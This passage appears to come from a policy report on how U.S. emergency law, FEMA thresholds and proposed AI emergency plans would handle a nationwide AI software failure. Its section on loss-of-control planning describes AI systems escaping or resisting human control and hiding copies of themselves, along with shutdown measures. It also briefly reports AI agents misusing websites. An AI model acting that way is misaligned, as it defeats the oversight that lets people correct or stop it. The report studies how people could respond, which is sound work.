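- organizations that answer to different authorities have to coordinate;
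- extra people and supplies have to be available at short notice;
- formal procedures have to exist for raising the level of the response.

The United States has a formal procedure in the declaration process, and FEMA and mutual aid provide extra people and supplies. The country is weakest at combining knowledge. A county knows how to report damage it can describe, but it has no obvious place to report an oddity it can't explain. Boin's *The Transboundary Crisis* (2019) argued that governments were still unprepared for crises that cross borders.

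### Local and state declarations

The sequence works better after the provider's announcement, because counties now know which software to distrust. A mayor or county board can then declare an emergency to hire temporary clerks without the usual bidding. How much a county can do alone depends on its state. According to Stienstra and colleagues, counties in Delaware, Texas and Wyoming can use only the powers that the state grants them, while counties in Arkansas, Kansas and Oregon have much more freedom.

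Benefit offices would gain the most from a governor's declaration. The governor could suspend state deadlines and let offices keep paying last month's amount until someone has checked each refusal. For food benefits, which are a federal program, the state would also need the Agriculture Department's agreement. Suspending deadlines and continuing payments would cost little and wouldn't depend on physical damage, so this is one of the parts of the sequence that would work best.

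The declarations come late, however, because nobody in Ohio understands the errors until the working day is over. Every governor can declare an emergency before an incident arrives, and the time difference gives governors in the West a chance to do so. At 9 a.m. in Ohio it is 6 a.m. in Oregon, where most pharmacies are still closed. If officials in Ohio had understood the errors by then, Oregon's governor could have warned the state's pharmacies before most of them opened.

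### Mutual aid when every state needs clerks

A state borrows staff through the Emergency Management Assistance Compact by accepting another state's offer, signing an agreement and later reimbursing the lender. Stienstra and colleagues report that between January 2024 and May 2025, 15,146 people went to 24 states through the compact on 541 missions, or about 28 people per mission.

In the scenario, every governor wants the same caseworkers and nurses for the same two weeks. A state whose benefit offices use different software could still lend some clerks, but the most useful thing to share would be a method. If Iowa's staff worked out a quick way to find the wrong records, Iowa could send the instructions to every other state without giving up any workers. States can do this by email, without using the compact.

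### Damage assessment and the arithmetic

A damage assessment team would find nothing to photograph and would have to work from overtime sheets and invoices. FEMA can do this remotely. It assessed public damage in Illinois virtually in 2026, according to NPR Illinois' *Documents show state's disaster request met FEMA's threshold* (2026), although the state had asked for in-person visits because it expected them to raise the total.

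The team would also leave out most of the loss, including the chain pharmacies' costs, a for-profit hospital's overtime and the benefits that families missed. Suppose the public costs it did count came to $0.90 per U.S. resident. The 2020 census counted about 331.4 million people, so the national total would be about $298 million. At $45 an hour, that would pay for 6.6 million hours of work, or about 83,000 people checking records full time for two weeks.

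A request for a major disaster declaration would probably fail before anyone considered these costs, because a software update doesn't fit the definition. If the President read the definition as generously as in 2020, or Congress widened it, FEMA would look for a cost of at least $2.01 per resident in each state, the current per capita indicator.

A state's cost is its population times $0.90, and its threshold is its population times $2.01, which is $1.16 million for Wyoming and $79.5 million for California. Population cancels out, so if the costs are spread evenly, either every state reaches its threshold or none does. The table shows the result for different costs.

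| Public cost per resident | National bill | Wyoming's cost | California's cost | States that reach the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.90 | $298 million | $0.52 million | $35.6 million | None |
| $1.50 | $497 million | $0.87 million | $59.3 million | None |
| $2.00 | $663 million | $1.15 million | $79.1 million | None |
| $2.01 | $666 million | $1.16 million | $79.5 million | All fifty |

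In this scenario, one cent per resident, or about $3 million nationally, is the difference between no state reaching the indicator and every state reaching it. A cost of $2.00 per resident is no larger for a state when other states are paying it too, but it is harder to bear than the same cost after a storm because the states can't lend each other staff.

The result depends as much on the assumption that the cost is spread evenly as on the total. If the same $298 million fell only on states with a combined population of 148 million or less, about 45% of the country, each would pay at least $2.01 per resident and reach the indicator. This could easily happen if some states had bought different software. A state that averaged $0.90 per resident could still have counties above their own indicator of $5.03 if the state's whole cost fell on counties with less than about 18% of its residents, such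 as those with large public hospitals.

Delaware's experience in 2026 suggests how FEMA would treat a county with modest costs. A winter storm in February caused public costs of $4.08 per resident statewide, more than twice the $1.94 indicator then in force. The President declared a major disaster on 29 May but made public assistance available only in Kent and Sussex counties. New Castle County, where more than half of Delaware's people live, had costs of only $0.50 per resident and received no public assistance. A typical county in the scenario would be more like New Castle than Kent or Sussex.

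A higher indicator would widen the gap. FEMA has used a per capita test since 1986, and in December 2020 it proposed raising both the indicator and the minimum cost of $1 million. If the indicator doubled to $4.02, an evenly spread failure could cost public bodies more than $1.3 billion before any state reached it. FEMA recommends raising the federal share of the costs when federal spending reaches $189 per resident of a state, and it would take about $63 billion in federal spending for every state to reach that level.

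### The governor's findings

The indicator is only a guide, so a governor could apply at $0.90 and argue that the state couldn't cope. Recent decisions suggest that this argument would be unlikely to succeed. The Arizona Daily Star opinion column *Arizona deserves to know why FEMA denied Globe* describes a request after floods that killed three people. Arizona first estimated its public damage at $33.5 million and later at about $96 million. FEMA concluded that the damage was not beyond the state's capabilities. The columnist could find no published method for deciding what a state can handle.

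Illinois had a stronger numerical case, since floods and tornadoes in eight counties in 2026 caused $27.6 million in damage, above the $24.9 million threshold. The state also argued that its damage was "concentrated, not evenly spread," whereas the governors in the scenario would have to argue the opposite. FEMA denied the request, and the governor is appealing. Stienstra and colleagues found that since January 2025, costs above the indicator have not consistently led to a declaration.

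States may also have less money of their own than FEMA assumes. Texas pays only $37 million of its $1.9 billion emergency response budget for 2027, and federal funding covers the rest, according to Texas Public Radio's *FEMA won’t help Texans after July 2026 floods* (2026). Texas's share of the scenario's bill would be $26.2 million, about 70% of the state's own contribution for the year. FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, said in October that states must have financial reserves to begin recovery. Texas's legislature doesn't hold a regular session every year, so adding to those reserves could take time.

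In the scenario, every state has the same cost per resident, so on that factor every governor should get the same answer. They would probably still get different answers, because FEMA also weighs other factors and the President can ignore its advice. An Associated Press analysis in Boston 25 News' *Trump is taking longer to approve disaster aid* found that in his second term Trump has approved 80% of major disaster requests from Republican governors and about 60% from Democratic ones. A White House spokesperson denied that politics affects these decisions. The figures don't account for differences between the disasters, so they can't show whether it does.

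The same analysis found that Trump has taken an average of a month and a half to approve a major disaster request, compared with about three weeks in his first term. In the scenario, the staff would have finished checking records about a month before an answer came.

An emergency declaration is a better route because it requires no per capita test or damage assessment. On Tuesday afternoon, while dangerous labels are still going out, a governor could truthfully write that the state needs federal help to save lives, but nobody in the capital knows about the labels. By Wednesday the provider has withdrawn the update, and the remaining work is mostly clerical. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, FEMA must consider whether other resources are inadequate, and it would probably conclude that a state can pay for this work itself.

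### What FEMA could supply

If the President declared an emergency in every state anyway, FEMA would normally pay 75% of the eligible costs, or about $224 million of the $298 million. Thirteen states, from California to Washington in order of cost, would exceed the usual $5 million limit, so the President would have to report to Congress.

The money would arrive as reimbursement, which would help a county that had paid for overtime but would not get the work done any sooner. FEMA's stocks of water, cots and generators would not help. Its staff could help states coordinate, but few FEMA employees know how to check a prescription or a benefit claim.

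Households might get FEMA grants. PolicyRisk reports that the maximum grant for needs other than housing has been $46,400 since 1 October 2026, and that people with serious immediate needs can receive $820. FEMA would have to decide whether these grants cover a missed food benefit. It would be quicker for the benefit office to correct the mistake and pay what it owes.

Private pharmacies would need another source of aid, such as disaster loans from the Small Business Administration. A governor can request these separately, but the agency would have to accept a software error as a disaster. A county's chance of getting money back would depend partly on which state it was in. Stienstra and colleagues count 28 states with a program that helps local governments pay for disasters and 15 with one for individuals.

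The President could also skip the governors, as he did in 2020. Under FEMA's rules, anyone, including a hospital association, can tell one of its regional administrators that an emergency is primarily a federal responsibility. But FEMA does not recommend this kind of declaration when other federal agencies can respond under their own authority, unless serious needs remain unmet. Money from the 2021 cyber law would also be doubtful, because an honest mistake may not count as an incident under that law.

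### The same failure with deaths

In the deadlier version, intake errors leave patients with heart attacks and strokes waiting, and some people take a week's worth of a drug every day. By 10 a.m. many hospitals have stopped trusting their intake software and gone back to paper. Their emergency rooms fill up, and they ask ambulances to take patients elsewhere. Over the following week 120 people die.

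Several steps now work much as the planners intended. Ambulance dispatchers know at once which hospitals are diverting patients, so local officials can see there is an emergency even though they don't know its cause. They can send ambulances to hospitals that never used the model and borrow nurses from the next county. The hospitals also complain directly to the provider, which withdraws the update at 1 p.m., four hours earlier than in the milder version.

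Governors also have an easier case, because lives are plainly at risk and each governor can describe the need in ordinary terms, such as nurses, ambulances and beds. They can send National Guard medics without waiting for Washington. FEMA could arrange for teams from other federal agencies, including public health strike teams, and reimburse public hospitals for emergency care. The President approved emergency declarations for twelve states in the January 2026 winter storm, so requests from many states at once would not be unusual. A declaration could also provide crisis counseling for bereaved families. The Congressional Research Service's 2023 report on terrorism described that help as available only for major disasters, but Stienstra and colleagues' 2026 list includes it for emergencies too.

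The deaths would strengthen a major disaster request much less. FEMA's factors for aid to governments don't include casualties, a gap the Arizona column criticizes. If emergency care raised the public cost to $1.40 per resident, the national bill would be $464 million, but no state would reach the per capita indicator.

For aid to households, casualties are only a supporting factor. FEMA combines its two main factors by dividing the estimated cost of the aid in dollars by the state's taxable resources in millions of dollars. When Wisconsin requested aid after storms and floods in August 2025, the estimate was $33.1 million and the state's taxable resources were $461.1 billion, for a ratio of 71.9. From 2008 to 2016, requests with a ratio above 25 were approved 85% of the time, and those below 10 were approved 10% of the time. The Government Accountability Office later found higher approval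 rates in every ratio group from 2020 to 2023.

Suppose three of the 120 deaths were in Wisconsin, and FEMA expected to pay each family the maximum of $46,400. The estimate would be $139,200 and the ratio 0.3. A flood that killed nobody but damaged several hundred homes would have a far higher ratio.

Spreading the deaths across the country also hides the total. If 120 deaths were distributed in proportion to population, about four would be in Ohio and probably none in Wyoming. A governor who saw only the state's own figures might not recognize a catastrophe. Most of the steps that work in this version do so because hospitals are overwhelmed in particular places, where dispatchers and governors can see the problem.

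### Are all disasters local?

The objection that every harm has a location already came up with the CrowdStrike outage. Emergency managers often shorten it to "all disasters are local," and they also use it to answer research on crises that cross borders. Robert Fenton, then FEMA's acting head, said in June 2026 that emergency management works best when local governments carry it out and states lead it.

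State and local authorities managed 28,469 incidents in fiscal 2025, according to National Emergency Management Association figures cited by Stienstra and colleagues. Governors issued 439 emergency or disaster declarations, and the President declared 61 major disasters. For every major disaster, there were hundreds of incidents managed without a presidential declaration.

The scenario supports the reply on consequence management. The pharmacist who knows that a customer takes her arthritis drug on Mondays will catch the wrong label, which no federal official could do. Ambulance dispatchers know which hospital still has beds. Pharmacies and county offices can also stop using the model without anyone's permission, which protects them from the source of the errors. If all of them did so at 9 a.m., the provider's delay would matter much less.

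In a flood, the people at the scene have the best information, so it makes sense for them to report upward. After the faulty update, each town has a few odd errors, and the provider has the records that connect them. The information has to go from one company to thousands of offices, and no local official can start that process. A town that switches the model off also can't stop the errors in the next town.

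Even after the update is gone, the local work depends on the provider. Suppose a benefit office handled 3,000 cases on Tuesday and the model got one in fifty wrong. The office doesn't know which sixty families need help, so its staff must check all 3,000 files. If the provider could identify the affected cases from its own records, staff would need to check only sixty. Much of the $298 million cost in the milder version comes from not having that list. Getting it within a day could save states and counties more than the $224 million FEMA would repay. Unless a contract or court order required the list, the provider could take as long as it liked to produce it.

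## Proposals for AI emergency plans, and what each leaves to the states

In the fifty-state scenario, the provider had no duty to tell anyone which cases its model got wrong. An emergency plan could assign such duties in advance, and researchers and officials have proposed several plans since 2024. The plans differ in what would trigger them, who would declare an emergency and who would lead the response. Most give states and localities little or no role.

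### Plans that begin with national security

Wasil, Smith and colleagues started this line of work with *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024). They examined how well federal officials could detect and respond to an AI system that escapes human control, the theft of a powerful model's weights by a foreign government, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. They borrowed their method from counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing what form they will take or when they will come. For each emergency, they wrote a plausible scenario and looked for points at which the government could detect the threat and respond.

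In the loss-of-control story, a company lets its newest model run much of its research because it fears a less careful competitor will do so first. Some employees think this is dangerous but don't know whom in government to call. Several of the paper's ten recommendations address that problem, including regular government interviews with AI companies' staff, a hotline whose operators can recognize an AI emergency, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. The paper also recommends drills and written plans that would take effect when "red lines" are crossed. A new federal unit would alert national security advisers. Wasil and colleagues wanted the government to decide in advance which agency would do what, because the risks could involve several departments.

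None of the ten recommendations gives states a job. That omission is easy to defend for the theft of model weights, but harder for a biological attack, because the first victims would arrive at local hospitals.

Since 2024, reporting requirements for AI have advanced further than response plans. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require reports from AI developers. In July 2025 the White House released its AI Action Plan, with a section on incident response. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organization, describes two of the plan's instructions. Federal agencies are to add AI to the playbooks that CISA writes for cyber incidents, and the Department of Homeland Security is to set up a center where operators of critical infrastructure can share information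 about AI threats.

The playbooks set out how federal agencies should handle major cyber incidents, defined in nearly the same words as significant incidents in the 2021 cyber law. The part on incident response applies to confirmed or suspected malicious activity, so it may not cover an accidental error that mixed up weeks and days on pharmacy labels. Neither instruction gives anyone the power to declare an AI emergency. Local governments could take part in the information center because many of them run hospitals and water systems, but they would do so as operators, not as the authorities responsible for the public.

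The CNAS proposal would fill several of these gaps. Egan and colleagues want a definition of an AI incident that covers three cases: someone attacks an AI system, someone uses AI to attack, or an AI system's failure or misuse endangers critical infrastructure or national security. The last case would cover the faulty update. They would include AI companies in the playbooks and the information center, since companies will probably notice trouble first. They would also make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, the lead agency for AI risks.

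They also propose a review board modeled on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major cyber incidents. That board completed only three investigations before the Trump administration dismissed its members in early 2025. Its members served part time, and it couldn't force companies to hand over information. The new board would have full-time members and subpoena power, and companies that cooperated would get some protection from liability. In August 2026, such a board could have examined the week after the attack on Hugging Face, a period OpenAI had left out of the independent review it arranged.

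The CNAS plan has little to do with states. Egan and colleagues propose a budget of $59.2 million a year for CAISI and a staff of 100, ten of whom would be liaisons to companies, other parts of the federal government and foreign countries. When they describe CISA's June 2024 simulation of an AI incident, they list the FBI, Microsoft, OpenAI and officials from four allied countries among the participants, but no state.

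CISA's existing power to issue emergency directives might help states more than anything new in the plan. A directive can make federal civilian agencies fix or disconnect a product within hours or days. In 2024, CISA gave them two days to disconnect a remote-access product with a critical flaw. The directives don't bind states or private companies, but CISA publishes them and encourages others to follow them. If CISA had ordered federal agencies to stop using the faulty model, every county would have had a public warning naming the product. But CISA would first have had to treat the model's errors as a threat to information security, which is doubtful when the computers are working normally.

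Other emergency powers fit worse. The National Emergencies Act lets the President use more than 130 other statutes, but Egan and colleagues found that 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under it have relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That act requires a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad, so a mistake by an American provider would not qualify.

### Plans for losing control of an AI system

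Other planners focus on one kind of emergency, an AI system that people can no longer control. RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the federal government, published several studies of this in 2025. Gruetzemacher (2026) summarizes them in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. He writes that Somani and colleagues emphasize organizational readiness and coordination among the many groups involved, while Boudreaux and colleagues argue that planning is urgent and focus on the institutions that have to exist first. States could have a role in either effort, but he does not mention them in his summary.

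A third RAND author, Vermeer, analyzed technical ways to stop a runaway AI system worldwide, including shutting down the internet and disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. Any county affected would then have its own local disaster.

Gruetzemacher's May 2026 paper gives more detail on who would do what. Its trigger, taken from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, is that AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If regaining control is impossible, no response plan will help, so only prevention is useful. For cases where it is possible but extremely costly, he separates hostile systems from accidents.

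If an AI system deliberately resisted control, officials would take increasingly drastic steps. They might begin by monitoring it more closely and isolating it, then cut off networks or computing power, and in the worst case shut down the power grid. These steps would need authorization at the level of national security decisions. For accidents, such as a group of AI systems competing for electricity faster than people can intervene, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt trading on a falling stock market. These would take effect without a declaration.

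After stopping the system, officials would have to eliminate the threat before restoring services, because a hostile system might have hidden copies of itself and could start again. In the meantime, hospitals and 911 centers might have to work without networks or power. Gruetzemacher's summary of the framework assigns no specific role to states, but he recommends protecting supplies of food, medicine and electricity so that shutdowns do less damage.

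He makes that recommendation because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they expect the harm it causes to be manageable. This is the paper's most useful idea for local governments. A county that can run its pharmacies and benefit offices on paper for a week therefore makes it easier for a company or a President to switch off a dangerous model.

The framework is meant only for catastrophes. OpenAI got its agents under control within days of recognizing them, and the provider in the fifty-state scenario could withdraw its update at any time. Neither case clearly meets the definition, though both needed a response.

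The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, is unusual in naming state agencies as partners. It works with them, federal officials, congressional staff and European counterparts to test how existing AI laws would handle a national security crisis. It notes that California, New York and the European Union require incident reports, but that "reporting is not response," and it knows of no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Its public description of this work is an agenda and doesn't specify who would declare an emergency or lead the response. Still, a state emergency manager who took part in one of its tests would learn which legal powers were missing. Gulf Coast officials could have learned about gaps in their own powers before the 2010 oil spill by joining spill exercises.

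### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. "Super intelligence" is his administration's preferred term for AI. The group's leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), they are supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, critical infrastructure providers and AI companies, a list that does not include governors or mayors.

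The group adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the group has three committees, with Michael leading the one on reporting and response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Michael's committee is to develop ways for AI companies to give the government early warnings and systematic notice of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues."

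In an incident, the Force could receive a company's report, bring agencies together and press the company to act. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would handle enforcement. The President's announcement and the published accounts of the first meeting mention no power to order a shutdown and no money for victims. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the group will recommend ways for the government to respond better, including by using its existing powers.

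Clayton has described one case of such pressure. Between May and August 2026, AI agents that Anthropic was testing submitted twenty incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organizations, repair their systems and prevent a repeat. He said that developers are responsible when their products hack websites, and that the Force is considering mandatory reporting. The State Department could get this help because it is part of the same government as the Force. A county whose website had the same problem has no announced way to reach the Force, except perhaps through Kupor's committee if the county runs critical infrastructure.

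Attorney General Todd Blanche set up the Justice Department's own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will serve as the department's main contact with the Force and keep the department's investigations from overlapping. That role does not cover state investigations, although California's attorney general has sued OpenAI and Alabama's has sent the company a subpoena. Prosecutors will tell the task force about AI cases when it asks. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* adds that they can skip this step if public safety is in immediate danger. The FBI is a member, so local police might reach the task force through an FBI field office.

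The Force is also temporary. The White House established it for 120 days, which would end around 12 February 2027 if counted from its first meeting. By early December it had met with AI companies about the voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and they want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January. These steps might prevent incidents, but none provides help to a hospital after one.

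The table compares five of these efforts.

| Effort | What would start it | Who would declare | Who would lead | States and localities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues, 2024 | A danger line set in advance | An emergency unit would alert national security advisers | Agencies assigned beforehand | No assigned role |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | For the playbooks, a major cyber incident | Not settled | Federal agencies, using CISA's playbooks | Possible members of the information center |
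| Egan and colleagues, 2025 | An event that fits an agreed definition | No new declaration | CAISI on AI risks, CISA on exercises | No assigned role in incident response |
| Gruetzemacher, 2026 | Loss of control | Nobody for accidents; national security officials for hostile systems | National authorities | None specified, though local supplies would need protection |
| Super Intelligence Force, 2026 | A company's report | Nobody | Clayton's group, with the FTC or Justice Department for enforcement | None announced |

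### China's choice to name the hazard

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and data security among the areas that need monitoring and prevention. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, take this as a sign that officials are thinking about catastrophes and not only ordinary software faults. In April 2025, Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

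As Zhang and colleagues explain, China's emergency law has four phases: prevention, early warning, rescue and rebuilding. In September 2025 a national standards committee applied those phases to generative AI in guidelines for companies. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and cover AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models.

An American governor would first have to argue over whether a software failure is a "natural catastrophe" or an "incident." Naming the hazard in advance avoids that argument, and a severity scale helps officials judge how large a response to make. But listing a hazard doesn't show that anyone can respond to it. Zhang and colleagues write that China's rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that its mechanisms for preventing catastrophes are underdeveloped.

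Their own recommendation is that developers test models for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to safety measures at each threshold. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes and say they are less interested in fire escapes. Most of the American proposals could also be said to focus more on prevention than on emergency response, which is mainly what local governments have to provide.

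### Limits on emergency powers

The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, argued in October 2026 that fear of AI could lead governors to claim emergency powers too early and keep them too long. Many state emergency laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. Once a governor declares an emergency, these laws may let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take private property.

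Its evidence comes from the pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution so that declarations end after 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Kentucky, Ohio and other states passed limits too. Cato's point is that these changes came after governors had already used the powers, when the argument had become partisan. It would rather set the rules for AI now, and it proposes these:

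- A governor would need objective findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company involved. Public anxiety or a company's own warning would not be enough.
- A declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days.
- Each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence, and the law would specify which powers apply to AI incidents.

Cato responds to the worry about speed by saying that none of this would stop a governor from acting in the first hours, which is mostly right for the time limits. In the milder version of the fifty-state scenario, staff finish checking records in two weeks, about when a 14-day declaration would lapse. In a year without a regular session, Texas's legislature might have to hold a special session, which is inconvenient, but the law could provide for one.

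The objective finding is more difficult. At 9 a.m. on the Tuesday of the scenario, Ohio has some odd labels and no explanation. An independent body would probably still be studying them when the provider withdrew the update at 5 p.m. Egan and colleagues warn that it may be unclear whether an incident involves AI, and Gruetzemacher notes that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. If a governor had to wait for proof of the cause, the emergency could be over before the governor could act.

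Much of this disagreement goes away if the evidence required depends on what the governor wants to do. Hiring clerks, moving nurses and extending benefit deadlines are reversible, and a governor can justify them by pointing to full emergency rooms without knowing the cause. Forcing a company to shut down a model could cut off hospitals in other states that use it, so it makes sense to require better evidence. California's proposed shutdown power partly follows this logic because it would require compelling evidence. But state officials would judge that evidence themselves, and a court would review the order only after it took effect.

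Triggers set in advance can also be both objective and fast. A stock exchange can halt trading without an independent study because the percentage drop that triggers a halt has already been agreed. Gruetzemacher's circuit-breakers and the red lines that Wasil and colleagues proposed work the same way. But they need something to measure, and no one keeps a national count of wrong pharmacy labels.

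### Three ways to change the law

Congress could amend the Stafford Act, extend the 2021 cyber law or write a new statute. The fifty-state scenario, which involves $298 million in public costs, is a fair test of each option.

Congress could add failures of computer or AI systems to the fires, floods and explosions listed in the Stafford Act's definition of a major disaster. Households would then have access to the programs that an emergency declaration leaves out. A short, specific addition would be safer than removing the word "natural," because that would reopen the argument that Congress settled in 1988.

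The new definition alone would not help in the scenario, though. Costs of $0.90 per resident would fall below the per capita indicator in every state, so Congress would also have to tell FEMA how to weigh an incident that costs every state a little. Governors would still have to apply and might wait weeks for an answer. Taxpayers would pay for the provider's mistake, because FEMA can't normally bill a company for an accident.

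The cyber law would need less rewriting. Congress could add AI failures to the events that allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to declare a significant incident, whether or not anyone had acted "without lawful authority." It should amend the 2021 law itself, because changing the definition in the law it was borrowed from could alter other duties that depend on it. The Secretary could then act the same day without waiting for state governors.

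But the fund was set up to pay for technicians and equipment, and most of the scenario's costs are for clerks' and nurses' time. Even if Congress let it cover wages, $298 million equals about fifteen years of funding at the $20 million a year Congress authorized. The Secretary's authority ends in November 2028. The provider would still be free to ignore any request for its records.

A separate statute could follow the oil spill model, in which the responsible party must act and pay even if it was not at fault. A developer would have to report a serious failure within hours, stop it, tell users which of their cases it affected, and pay for repairs. A federal officer could give orders if the developer refused, and a fund could pay local governments first and collect from the developer later. In the scenario, the benefit office with 3,000 cases would get a list of the sixty it needed to check.

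Some pieces of such a law already exist. Zhang and colleagues describe a European code of practice under which companies report serious disruptions of critical infrastructure within two days, and a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Clayton's view that developers are responsible for what their products do also supports such a law, although the White House accord is voluntary.

The new statute would also be the hardest to write. Congress would have to decide who is responsible when several companies are involved or when anyone can download the model, and the fund would need its own source of money in case a developer couldn't pay. The government would need staff who could judge a company's repair plan. CAISI had about $10 million in fiscal 2025 and has no record of directing a response like the Coast Guard's.

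| Change | Who could act first | What it would pay for | Effect on the source | States' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add AI failures to Stafford major disasters | A governor, by asking | Urgent public costs and some aid to households | None | Request and manage the aid |
| Extend the cyber declaration | Secretary of Homeland Security | Technicians and equipment | Advice and technical help only | Receive help, with no vote |
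| Create a responsible-party duty | The company, by law | Whatever the company owes | Company must stop the failure or face orders | Depends on what Congress writes |

If Congress could pass only one of these, the responsible-party duty would do the most good, because only it would get the update withdrawn sooner and give counties the list of affected cases. Extending the cyber declaration would be a quick, cheap stopgap, most useful when an AI failure also damages computers. The Stafford amendment would matter most after a longer failure that cost people wages or benefits.

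States would have reason to watch the drafting of a federal statute because, as Zhang and colleagues note, Congress can override state AI laws, while an executive order generally can't. A statute that replaced California's reporting law without requiring the federal government to share the reports it receives with states would leave every state knowing less than California does now. The Deepwater Horizon response also showed that governors and parish presidents may not accept a federal commander they have never worked with. The statute could require each developer's response plan to include state emergency offices, and require regular exercises that involve them.

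Congress would also have to say what happens when two of these laws apply at once. After a long failure, FEMA might reimburse a county for overtime that the developer also owed. Admiral Allen warned about the same overlap after the 2010 oil spill, and Congress hasn't resolved it for oil spills. For AI, Congress could decide at the start that FEMA pays first, so that the county isn't short of cash, and that the government then bills the company, even if the failure was an accident.
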